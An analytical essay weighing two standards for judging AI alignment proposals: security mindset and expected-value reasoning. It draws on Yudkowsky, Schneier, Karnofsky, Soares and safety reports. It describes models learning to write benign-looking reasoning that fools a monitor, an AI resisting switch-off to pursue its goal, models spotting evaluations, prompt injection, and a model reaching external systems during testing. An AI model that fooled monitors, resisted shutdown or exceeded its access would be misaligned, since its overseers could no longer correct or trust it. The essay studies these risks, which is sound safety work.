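# Security mindset and expected-value judgment as standards for alignment proposals

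## Two standards for judging an imperfect safety proposal

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a system will learn. A system is misaligned when its behaviour tends to conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes two ways this can happen. Sometimes the goal people specify doesn't match what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In other cases, the system learns the wrong lesson from its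 training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

An alignment proposal is any technique, research direction or plan meant to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. The catastrophe that alignment researchers worry about is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only by accepting extreme losses, or not at all. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think it could end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

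No existing proposal guarantees safety. Developers usually try to make a model helpful and harmless by training it towards answers that human raters like, but human approval is a flawed proxy for good behaviour, so models trained this way sometimes flatter the user. Developers also train models to resist attacks, but they need specific examples of an attack to train against, and attackers keep finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that crowd-sourced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Mathematical proofs of safety would be stronger, but current methods do not scale to large models, and the proofs assume that conditions in use match conditions in testing. Testing has also become harder because models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann,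 2026) described AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing.

Methods that do well now may not hold up later. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI developer Anthropic, as saying that the field is still working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman.

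Alignment proposals have known gaps. People assess them by two standards, which often lead to opposite conclusions.

### The two decision rules

The security standard is not to rely on a proposal that has a plausible, unblocked failure path. A failure path is a specific sequence of events by which the proposal would fail to prevent a catastrophe. The critic has to say what happens, in what order, and why nothing stops it, rather than only that something might go wrong.

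Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a developer could have a second model monitor that reasoning and halt the first one at any sign of sabotage. If the developer also penalises the first model during training whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, whether or not the underlying behaviour has changed. Bengio and colleagues report that models trained to produce benign reasoning can learn misleading behaviour. Once the flags stop, the developer might take this as a good sign and give the model wider permissions, which the model could then use in ways nobody intended. The scheme fails the security standard because each step is plausible and nothing in the scheme interrupts the sequence.

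Probability matters to that verdict only in deciding whether the path is plausible enough to take seriously. After that, the verdict is the same whether the sequence would happen one time in ten or one time in a thousand, and however many other paths the scheme has closed. The developer can block this path, for instance by never training against the monitor, and then ask critics to look for another. The rule comes from security mindset, the habit of asking how someone or something could make a system fail and which assumptions its safety depends on.

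Under the expected-value standard, an assessor does a sum instead:

**value of the proposal = (risk without it − risk with it) × stakes − costs**

The risk without the proposal is the probability of catastrophe if nobody adopts it. The risk with the proposal has to cover every remaining route to catastrophe, including routes nobody has thought of and any new danger the proposal creates. The stakes measure how bad the catastrophe would be, in the same units as the costs. If the result is positive, the proposal is worth adopting. If money or researchers are short, the assessor picks the proposals with the highest results. A failure path still counts, but only as part of the risk with the proposal, and only in proportion to its probability.

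Policymakers already make comparisons like this. When a company wants to release a model whose parameters anyone can download, one approach is to estimate the "marginal risk", which is how much the release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues note that making this estimate is complex in practice, and that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

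### One proposal, two verdicts

In a hypothetical case, the baseline risk of catastrophe is 20%, and it falls to 15% if developers adopt the monitoring scheme. A critic has found the failure path described above, and everyone who examines it finds it convincing.

The example's figure of 20% is within the range people in the field give, though they are not all estimating the same event. The example does not depend on which estimate is closest. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate for extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the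 existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

Judged by expected value, the scheme is worth adopting if its drawbacks amount to less than 5% of the stakes, because it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05, from 0.20 to 0.15. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, roughly eight billion people, that reduction saves 400 million lives in expectation. A monitor takes only some computing power and engineers' time, so by this standard the scheme should be adopted quickly.

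The security verdict takes even less work. A plausible failure path exists and nothing blocks it. Do not rely on the scheme.

The advocate and the critic can both accept the 20%, the 15% and the failure path without contradiction. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, all consistent with what people know today. Without the scheme, 20 of them end in catastrophe; with it, 15 do. If we assume for simplicity that the scheme never causes a catastrophe of its own, it prevents catastrophe in 5 futures, fails to prevent it in 15, and changes nothing in the 80 that would have gone well anyway. The advocate is looking at the 5 prevented catastrophes, while the critic is looking at all 20 futures that needed the scheme, where it fails three times out of four. A remaining risk of 15% already implies that failure paths exist, and the critic has described one of them.

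This holds only if the 15% estimate already accounts for the failure path. If the advocate assumed that the monitor could not be fooled, the critic's discovery is new information and the estimate should go up. It might rise to 19%, which would shrink the benefit from five percentage points to one. The advocate and the critic would then be disagreeing about how well the scheme performs, which people can do just as easily when they share a standard.

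Assessors using the two standards can also disagree about real safeguards. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. Bengio and colleagues collect the success rates that developers reported for these attacks on major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, when an attacker had ten attempts. The rates fell over that period but were still relatively high at the end. An assessor using the expected-value standard would count the decline as real progress, while one using the security standard would focus on the good chance a patient attacker still has of getting in.

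### Three questions behind the word "works"

Much of the disagreement in these exchanges comes from the word "works". A software product can do its job for customers and still be insecure. The essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* applies this distinction to AI, arguing that building useful AI can include building a powerful adversary, so the usual effort to make a good product may not deal with the security problem. Even when everyone has safety in mind, asking whether an alignment proposal works can mean at least three things.

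The monitoring scheme is not a solution, because developers who adopted it would still have to worry about a 15% risk of catastrophe. The failure path is enough to show this, and the scheme's advocate can admit it without weakening their case.

Whether the scheme is worth doing depends on how it compares with the baseline, and it compares well. A flaw matters only to the extent that it reduces the scheme's five-point advantage. Imperfect methods can be worth having in practice too. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers often lack incentives to use them.

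*Is it enough to rely on when deploying a system?* Unlike the other two questions, this one requires a view about how much risk is acceptable for a particular system in a particular use. Other safety-critical industries answer it with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. No industry with a tradition of safety cases would accept a 15% chance of catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, thinks companies would have to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk that people accept from nuclear reactors.

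The baseline can also change when the question is whether to rely on the scheme. A researcher deciding what to work on may compare the scheme with running the same AI system without a monitor, which carries a 20% risk. A developer deciding whether to switch the system on can also compare it with leaving the system off. If the risk with the system off were, say, 3%, deploying it with the monitor would add 12 percentage points of risk, even though the monitor cuts the risk of deployment from 20% to 15%. Both calculations use the expected-value formula, but they lead to different recommendations because they compare different actions.

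OpenAI faced a question of this kind in August 2026, about training rather than deployment, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it tightened its controls on network access, permissions and the closed environments in which it runs its models. Each of these safeguards will have gaps. The company evidently thought them worth improving, but not yet good enough for the run to go ahead.

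A person can hold all three answers at once. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* is an example. The essay is pessimistic about finding any fully reliable safeguard against systems far smarter than people, so it does not treat interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a solution. It still supports pursuing interpretability, with the aim of maximising the chance of catching misalignment. As for relying on interpretability, the essay leaves three options: don't build such systems, hope that automated researchers find better methods first, or deploy without full reliability and "roll the dice".

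Read literally, the security standard is about what can be relied on, and the expected-value standard is about what is worth doing. They conflict when someone uses one to answer the other's question. A critic does this by arguing that nobody should fund the monitoring scheme because it has a failure path, and an advocate does it by treating the five points as a reason to deploy. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* builds on a related distinction between believing that things will go badly and choosing to work on the cases where they do.

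### What remains in dispute

Sorting out the questions removes some of the disagreement, but I suspect few of the people involved would say it removes most. This is partly because both rules, as stated above, are cruder than what their defenders believe.

Defenders of the security standard do not demand proof of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known of them, grants in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* that extra layers behind a strong main defence can be wise, and that people with security mindset sometimes fail anyway. Defenders of this standard also do not think that AI is simply another case of computer security. *AI safety mindset*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, points out that the AI should not be an adversary at all if everything goes right, but calls this a large "if". Careful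 users of the expected-value standard know that the 20% and the 15% are guesses, and they count the harm a proposal might do as well as the good.

Four points of dispute survive these refinements, and each bears on a different part of the monitoring example.

- **Whether anything is searching for the failure.** If the failure path needs a rare coincidence, it may account for a sliver of the 15%. Under adversarial selection, where some process seeks out the rare conditions that make a system fail, the same path could account for most of it.
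- **How much a partial improvement is worth when success is unlikely.** The example simply assumes a gain of five points. The same monitor might gain far less in a world where the baseline risk is 99%, and some defenders of the security standard think that the real world is close to that one.
- **Whether several imperfect safeguards add up.** If three safeguards each removed a quarter of the remaining risk, 20% would fall to about 8%. If one failure path defeats all three, it may stay near 15%. Anthropic is hopeful on this point: Anthropic proposes many largely independent lines of defence, and expects them to remove almost all of the risk of unwittingly putting misaligned agents of roughly human-expert ability in a position to cause severe harm.
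- **What the alternative is, and whether a flawed proposal can do harm.** The 20% baseline assumes that developers would otherwise go ahead unprotected. If they would have waited or used something better, the true baseline is lower. And if the monitor reassures people who ought to be worried, the risk with it could be higher than the risk without it.

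## The case for rejecting a proposal that has a plausible way to fail

The phrase "security mindset" comes from computer security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised it in March 2008 with an essay that first ran in *Wired* as *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*. In the version on his own website, *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to fill in with the address where the manufacturer should send them. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody he named. Similarly, when he encountered SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

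Schneier wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers study failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, suggested a better distinction, which is that engineers mostly plan for unintelligent failures, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security people plan for failures that somebody causes on purpose. Cahalan added that unintelligent failures are often far more likely, so in practice it can be wiser to listen to the engineer.

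Schneier's essay describes a habit and gives no rule for rejecting things. In one of his examples, a student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. She worked out how a thief could do the same, then asked whether the lax security might still make sense for the dealership. Schneier wondered about the dealership's liability and insurance, but he didn't say it had to change anything. A dealership that expects to lose one car in twenty years could notice the flaw and reasonably leave it unfixed. Getting from the habit to the security standard takes further argument, much of which Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied.

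### Random inputs and searched inputs

Yudkowsky made his version of this case in 2017, in a dialogue on ordinary paranoia that MIRI published. Amber, a philanthropist, asks why security should be a separate subject when programmers already try to stop their programs from misbehaving. Coral, a security professional who voices Yudkowsky's views, answers with a calculation.

Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input per session. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. Suppose also that 10^100 of them make the program do something its designer never intended. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is a tiny share of the total:

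**10^100 ÷ 10^2,400 = 10^−2,300**

If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the average wait for a bad one is about 10^2,291 seconds. The universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Neither random testing nor users will ever find the fault by chance.

An attacker who understands the program doesn't have to try inputs at random. In a simpler case, a program misbehaves only if the input starts with one particular string of eight bytes. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such strings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. But if the program checks the bytes one by one, and takes slightly longer to respond when more of them match, an attacker who can time the responses precisely can find each byte in at most 256 tries, and all eight in at most 2,048.

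Amber concludes that the difficulty lies in facing a clever opponent. Coral says she is almost right, but that the optimisation matters more than the opponent. Any process that pushes systematically towards particular outcomes can drive a system into states its designers never imagined, whether or not anyone intends harm. A failure rate measured under ordinary conditions is then of little use to the designer, so people who hold the security standard are not reassured to hear that a failure is one in a million. For AI, the argument applies only if something in the system's training or operation searches out such states, and whether anything does is disputed.

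Coral also draws the encouraging conclusion that a designer who can build a program with no bad inputs at all doesn't have to outwit attackers, however clever they are.

### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

Yudkowsky divides security mindset into an easier and a harder part. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining how someone might attack a system and blocking each attack. The harder part is examining one's own reasons for thinking the system is safe, and redesigning it so that the argument for its safety depends on fewer of them.

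His main example is a computer that checks passwords. An attacker might read the file that holds them, so an ordinary paranoid programmer puts the file in a protected area of the disk. In case the attacker gets in anyway, the programmer encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. Coral points out that the computer can still recover every password, because it has to do so whenever somebody logs in. An attacker might trick the computer into recovering passwords and handing them over.

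A better design never stores the passwords. When a user chooses one, the computer runs it through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse, and keeps only the result. At the next login, it hashes whatever the user types and checks whether the two hashes match. Someone who steals the file gets only hashes, and typing a hash into the login box doesn't work. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

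Amber isn't convinced that this is a different kind of thinking. She argues that hiding a key also makes the attacker's job harder, since they now have to steal two things. Coral asks why Amber doesn't hide seven keys in seven places. If an attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key, they would find all seven only once in ten million attempts. But the chances aren't independent, because an attacker who has found the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other keys are on the same disk. The code that hides the fourth key may even contain the bug that let them in.

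In *Security Mindset*, the security engineer elspood (2022) describes testing an organisation's website every year and reporting the same hole each time. The hole allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker types code into a form that later runs in other visitors' browsers. The organisation kept filtering out the attack text in the latest report instead of fixing the flaw, and elspood kept getting past the filters. The fix was to encode the text whenever the site displayed it, so that browsers wouldn't treat it as code. Still, elspood recommends keeping lists of known attacks. The software industry had to see many bad fixes for this flaw before people understood what a good one looked like.

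Some false assumptions look harmless. Companies sent out automated emails with a return address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. Yudkowsky takes the story from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a response to Schneier's essay that appeared on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A company could have avoided the trouble by working out that sensitive messages might arrive at the address, but that depends on somebody being clever enough. Refusing to use an address it didn't control would have protected the company even if nobody had foreseen the problem.

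Coral says the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, similarly treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody has shown how to use it to steal data. A crash means some part of the code doesn't behave as they believed, so they can no longer be sure what else it might do.

One failure path can count for so much because Yudkowsky takes it as proof that the designers misunderstood their own system, and they relied on that understanding when they judged everything else to be safe. Someone estimating risk would instead list the path with its probability. In the monitoring example, never training against the monitor is ordinary paranoia, because the scheme still depends on a model's written reasoning revealing what it will do.

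How much a discovery like this should lower confidence depends on the case. A bug in the login code is strong evidence about that code but weak evidence about the backup system. An expected-value assessor can accept Yudkowsky's point and raise their estimate of the unknown risks after every surprise, while denying that one surprise is always enough reason to reject the whole proposal.

### The safety story

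The harder part of security mindset is mostly work on what Coral calls the safety story, the argument for why a system is safe, including every assumption it needs. To improve the story, she suggests writing it down and then removing any language that expresses a hope, though she warns that this probably won't work. For example, "Nobody can guess the password" is a prediction that attackers will fail. Amber tries saying that the password is "too hard" to guess, then that it has "enough" entropy, but Coral rejects both because they only express what the designer wants.

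She is looking for two factual claims. The first is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random choice from 2^50 possibilities. The second is that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. This second claim depends on three more: that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

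In a month (about 2.6 million seconds), 300,000 connections each making one guess a second would make about 780 billion guesses, which roughly matches the figure of a trillion. With 2^50 (about 1.1 × 10^15) possible passwords, a trillion guesses would find the right one in about one of every 1,100 such attacks. So a good safety story can still leave some probability of failure, and the security standard, at least as Yudkowsky practises it, allows numerical estimates.

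A number becomes a problem when it depends on an assumption that nobody has written down, and Coral's example also relies on such an assumption. The one-second delay only slows down attackers who guess through the login system. If an attacker steals the file of hashes, and the hash is quick to compute, they can test guesses on their own computer. At a billion guesses a second, they would try all 2^50 possibilities in 13 days.

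Coral also wants the story to include a primary defence, one that the designer expects to hold by itself. She imagines an amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, reasoning that nobody could break all twenty. She says an NSA intern would crack the result in an afternoon. A plan with several measures that each might work has no primary defence, even if its author calculates that together they will probably be enough. Coral allows that two true assumptions are better than one false one, so the simplest story isn't always the best.

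### Safety that doesn't depend on the AI's limits

In an aside from the dialogue, Yudkowsky applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. He describes a conversation about measuring how fast such a system was improving, so that it wouldn't do too much unsupervised thinking if it made a breakthrough overnight. The other person thought an AGI was unlikely to gain power so quickly. Yudkowsky replied that it shouldn't be anybody's job to guess, and that if a program would hurt people at some possible speed of self-improvement, the programmers have written the wrong program.

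Yudkowsky would have an AI system measure its own improvement and suspend itself once it passed a set limit, until a programmer had checked what had changed. If this worked as intended, it would protect people whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond. A stop button is worse because it protects people only if the programmer is present and reacts in time. For the same reason, he would let the system use only methods that an operator has approved, rather than any method that nobody has forbidden.

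The suspension rule itself assumes that the system can measure its own improvement and won't find a way around the limit. Yudkowsky acknowledges that some other mistake could stop the design from working, but he considers that a better problem than a system that hurts people even when it works as designed.

The most demanding version of the idea is a 2016 thought experiment in Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. He asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it selects. If they would expect a catastrophe, he wants them to treat that as a bug, however sure they are that the AI will never have such powers. He compares this to NASA discovering that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets lined up. The engineers would conclude that the program was handling some general case wrongly, even if the planets weren't due to line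 up for a hundred years. An AI can pass the test either by using unlimited power well or by detecting that something strange has happened and shutting itself down.

The monitoring scheme fails the omnipotence test. A misaligned model that knew exactly how the monitor would react to every sentence could get anything past it. The scheme therefore protects people only while the model's abilities stay below some unknown level.

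The test belongs with a broader design rule, the non-adversarial principle, that designers should never have to outwit their own system. An AI with a goal searches for a plan that will achieve it. If some possible plans would harm people or get around a safeguard, the designers are relying on the search not to find them, and to be sure it won't, they would have to think of everything it might cover. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to avoid this. The designers can align the AI well enough in some area that they wouldn't mind whatever it found there, or they can keep it from searching that area. Trying to make a harmful search fail is only a fallback.

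Fallbacks are still worth having. Yudkowsky would first design an AI that doesn't seek unapproved contact with the outside world, and might then put its hardware in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, in case the design was wrong. Nuclear engineers likewise build containment structures around reactors they don't expect to melt down.

The principle is a requirement that a good design would meet, but nobody has produced such a design for a very capable system. A smart enough AI that is looking for ways to fetch coffee will find that it can't fetch any once somebody has switched it off, so it will also look for ways to stay switched on. Many useful searches seem to lead to unwanted ones in the same way.

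### Why failure is the default expectation

These heavy demands make sense only if an ordinary, imperfect design is likely to go badly wrong. Part of the evidence for this comes from the history of software. elspood, who has worked on both attack and defence since 2000, used to tell developers that security doesn't happen by accident. A system will be open to any failure that nobody designed it to withstand. For every new feature, elspood had development teams come up with at least three "abuser stories", which describe ways someone might misuse it. In an online shop, for example, a customer might order 2^64 + 1 items, which is more than a standard 64-bit counter can hold, try to pay minus $100, or type code into the order details.

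Most engineers found it hard to think this way, although one or two "champions" in a team made a big difference. After many years, elspood had found scalable ways to prevent only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. These methods usually made it impossible for a developer to introduce the mistake. Buffer overflows, in which an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, disappeared from web applications once developers no longer had direct access to memory management. But elspood suspects that AI researchers wouldn't accept restrictions of that kind.

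This is one practitioner's experience, and the conclusion goes well beyond it. elspood thinks people should expect total annihilation by default from an extremely capable AI that nobody has aligned, but admits to being unable to describe the exact chain of events, and appeals to intuition from 20 years of watching software go wrong. The security standard in its strict form requires a critic to produce a specific failure path. elspood instead puts the burden of proof on a system's builders, and counts the system as unsafe until they show otherwise. This standard is much harder to meet, because a developer can't satisfy it by answering every objection critics have thought of so far.

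Software's record is also somewhat reassuring, because insecure software usually remains useful. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. elspood uses the example to show that companies have little incentive to prevent breaches when much of the harm falls on other people. It also shows that people can live through many security failures. Anyone arguing from software to AI therefore needs some reason to think that AI failures would be worse.

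One such reason, given in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, is that a mistake in an ordinary program tends to make it break or do something stupid, while an AI that isn't quite what its makers wanted might pursue some other target very effectively. Another is that developers may not be able to learn from failures in time. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) observes that developers improve today's AI by trial and error. MIRI expects many of the problems that matter for smarter-than-human AI not to appear in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". The organisation with the cross-site scripting flaw could get its fix wrong every year and try again, but AI developers won't have that option if MIRI is right. Somebody who expects AI to go wrong first in small and visible ways has much less reason to apply the security standard before the first serious failure.

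### Plans that miss the hard part

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, took a different approach in July 2022, reviewing about a dozen alignment proposals and arguing that most didn't address the central difficulty. *A central AI alignment problem*, an earlier post of his, describes that difficulty. He predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in areas far outside their training, but that their alignment won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He compares it to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented birth control.

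One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep an AI pursuing any chosen goal through a sharp jump in its capabilities. Researchers couldn't reliably build an AI that kept trying to make as much diamond as possible, and diamond is far easier to define than truth. A second plan, eliciting latent knowledge, was to train another system to report what the main AI knows. He expected the reporting system to stop understanding the main AI once the main AI developed unfamiliar concepts. If the reporting system did keep up, people would face the same problem of keeping it honest. Eric Drexler's proposal was to divide AI into narrow services. Soares thought the services would either be too weak to matter or include one capable enough to pose the whole alignment problem again.

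A security engineer looks for ways a plan could fail, whereas Soares asks whether it would solve the hard problem if it achieved everything its author hoped for. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions passes Soares's test. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, which might allow people to understand the concepts of a very alien mind. Soares expects the research to fail, but he's glad that someone is doing it. He writes that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated projects like this, he would start to think the odds might be favourable. This reasoning is much closer to expected-value judgment than to a demand for one unassailable defence.

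In his review, Soares argued mostly with imaginary versions of the researchers, consulted few of them, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of their ideas. People working on eliciting latent knowledge disputed his description and said they hadn't intended the method to deal with a sharp left turn. His case also depends on whether the turn will happen, and several of the researchers he discussed think it unlikely. If training continues to shape a system's goals as its abilities grow, most of his objections are much weaker.

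Soares doesn't tell people to abandon the plans he criticises. He "full-throatedly" supports more work on interpretability, and he thinks some shallow measures are worth implementing, such as having an AI request clarification when its training data are ambiguous. He objects to where the field as a whole puts its effort, because he expects "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard.

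### When no proposal passes

Yudkowsky doesn't ask for this level of care with all software. Coral says it matters most for programs that are on the internet or that control money or other valuables. When Amber calls her demands extreme, Coral mentions hackers taking over internet-connected lightbulbs, but concedes that Amber may not mind much if her lightbulb helps attack a store in Estonia. Coral says she isn't recommending a policy, only describing what happens to people who don't follow it. That leaves room for a manufacturer to sell the lightbulb and fix bugs as they appear, provided the worst outcome is tolerable.

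Someone can hold this position and still think alignment is possible. MIRI expects that AI can in principle be built without the defects it describes, though it treats this as a long-term hope. Soares calls the problem "normally hard" and blames the lack of effort.

When a design fails the standard, the first step is to look for another. Rejecting the encrypted password file led to hashing, a simpler and safer design that already existed. Yudkowsky similarly says that if an AGI would hurt people if it became powerful enough, its developers should design a different one. MIRI thinks that nobody has found a better design for smarter-than-human AI, and that nobody will before the leading companies succeed in building it, which leaves not building it as the remaining choice. MIRI's current statement calls human extinction the default outcome and says that "the only reasonable response is to stop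 AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem.

MIRI passed the same judgement on its own work. It was founded in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but turned to alignment within a few years. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their own research directions, or anyone else's, would produce results in time. It has since moved much of its effort into public communication and policy, and in 2025 its governance team drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Whether governments could make such an agreement work does not affect whether any current alignment proposal is good enough to rely on.

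The recommendation to stop doesn't depend on the security standard alone. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Someone who accepted that figure and thought a halt was possible would favour one on expected-value grounds too. People who believe the risk is far lower, but still refuse to proceed without a sound argument for safety, rely more on the security standard.

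Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to MIRI's condition for resuming AI development, which treats alignment as a problem that researchers could solve once and then safely proceed. Großmann argues that people's intentions conflict and change, and that no general guarantee is available for a complex AI system in open-ended use. Waiting for a solution could therefore last forever and delay protections that people need now. Großmann agrees with Yudkowsky's side that a general guarantee calls for worst-case analysis, and that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. But if a complete safety story is out of reach in principle, refusing to build without one would be a permanent ban, and MIRI would have to say how incomplete a story it could accept.

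## The case for crediting a proposal with the risk it removes

Rejecting a safety proposal doesn't remove the danger that prompted it. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. So if a critic finds a way the proposal could fail, people who judge by expected value also want the critic to show that another option would leave less risk.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the analogy of a mosquito net to distinguish three claims: that the net has holes, that it won't help, and that the person under it will catch malaria. A critic can prove the first claim without proving either of the others.

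A proposal can also be worth something when it fails, provided that people notice in time and can try again. Suppose a safeguard has a 30% chance of making a system safe. If it fails, there is an even chance that somebody notices before the harm becomes permanent, and a second attempt, informed by the first, has a 40% chance of working. The overall chance of success is then:

**0.30 + (0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40) = 0.44**

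Nearly a third of that total comes from cases where the safeguard didn't work. Similarly, a monitor that models will eventually outgrow still provides protection until they do, and developers can learn from whatever it flags what their models are inclined to try. All of this depends on the 50% chance of noticing in time. MIRI, which expects developers to get only one critical try at many of the hardest problems, would presumably put that chance near zero, and the total would fall back to 30%.

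Karnofsky also put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field working on misaligned AI stopped growing and had no surprising insights. He imagined that developers would build roughly human-level AI and try to keep it safe with methods people could already describe, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, or testing models very heavily for bad behaviour. These methods might be good enough for systems of that level, even if they would fail on much smarter ones. Safe systems could then greatly outnumber dangerous ones, and people could use the safe ones to do alignment research or to demonstrate the danger clearly enough to make governments act.

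He admitted that this sketch lacks security mindset and that anyone could easily name ways for it to fail. He considered three objections, each of which he thought less than 50% likely to be right: AI might shoot past human level too quickly, human-level ability might bring misaligned ambitions with it, or a few dangerous systems might defeat many safe ones. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, at least one would be right 78% of the time. That would leave a 22% chance that all three are wrong, which is compatible with his claim, since he was only claiming that success had better than a one-in-ten chance.

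One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope was that the best models of early 2023 had gone through very little reinforcement learning, so they had few chances to learn that deceiving a supervisor can be rewarded. That reason has since weakened. Karnofsky guessed that models would go through more reinforcement learning, and they have, as the size of the training run that OpenAI paused in August 2026 suggests.

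### Learning from proposals that fail

While Karnofsky credited flawed proposals for their chance of working, Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, was more interested in what researchers learn from proposals that fail. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), Shimi wrote that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal, but that the field was still making progress.

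He took his evidence from the history of science. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Computer scientists who study which problems are hard to solve have learned more by asking why they are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. The phrase "productive mistakes" goes back to the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes in the right direction. Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's last theorem through a conjecture the two had formulated.

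Shimi applied this to alignment research at the time. He disagreed with the problem statement in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" and with every solution it proposed, but the paper had pushed other researchers to either solve the problem or explain why it couldn't be solved. He was also unsure whether Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis was true, but still wanted more work on it. He thought any one angle on a problem yields less over time, so the field would do better with varied researchers than with ten copies of its best one.

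In terms of the expected-value formula, Shimi adds to a proposal's benefit whatever it contributes to later proposals. This benefit is real, but it is very hard to estimate and easy to exaggerate. One reader pointed out that plenty of ideas that looked like garbage at first really were garbage, and that a mistake that turns out to be useful for something else doesn't help, because the field has to solve this particular problem. Another reader cited the proof that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. If alignment is similarly impossible, the most valuable discovery would be a proof of that, and a community that assumes every failure is a step forward might never look for one. Shimi replied that he was open to such arguments.

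Productive mistakes also take time, and Shimi thought the field might have only 5 to 15 years. They must do little harm as well. A mistaken theory wastes some months of its author's work, while a mistaken belief that a powerful system is safe could do far more damage. His argument therefore supports funding flawed proposals but not relying on them.

### A lower goal for interpretability

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out exactly what computations go on inside neural networks, has rebuilt its whole programme around partial results. The team used to aim at reverse-engineering networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why it had given up that aim over the previous year.

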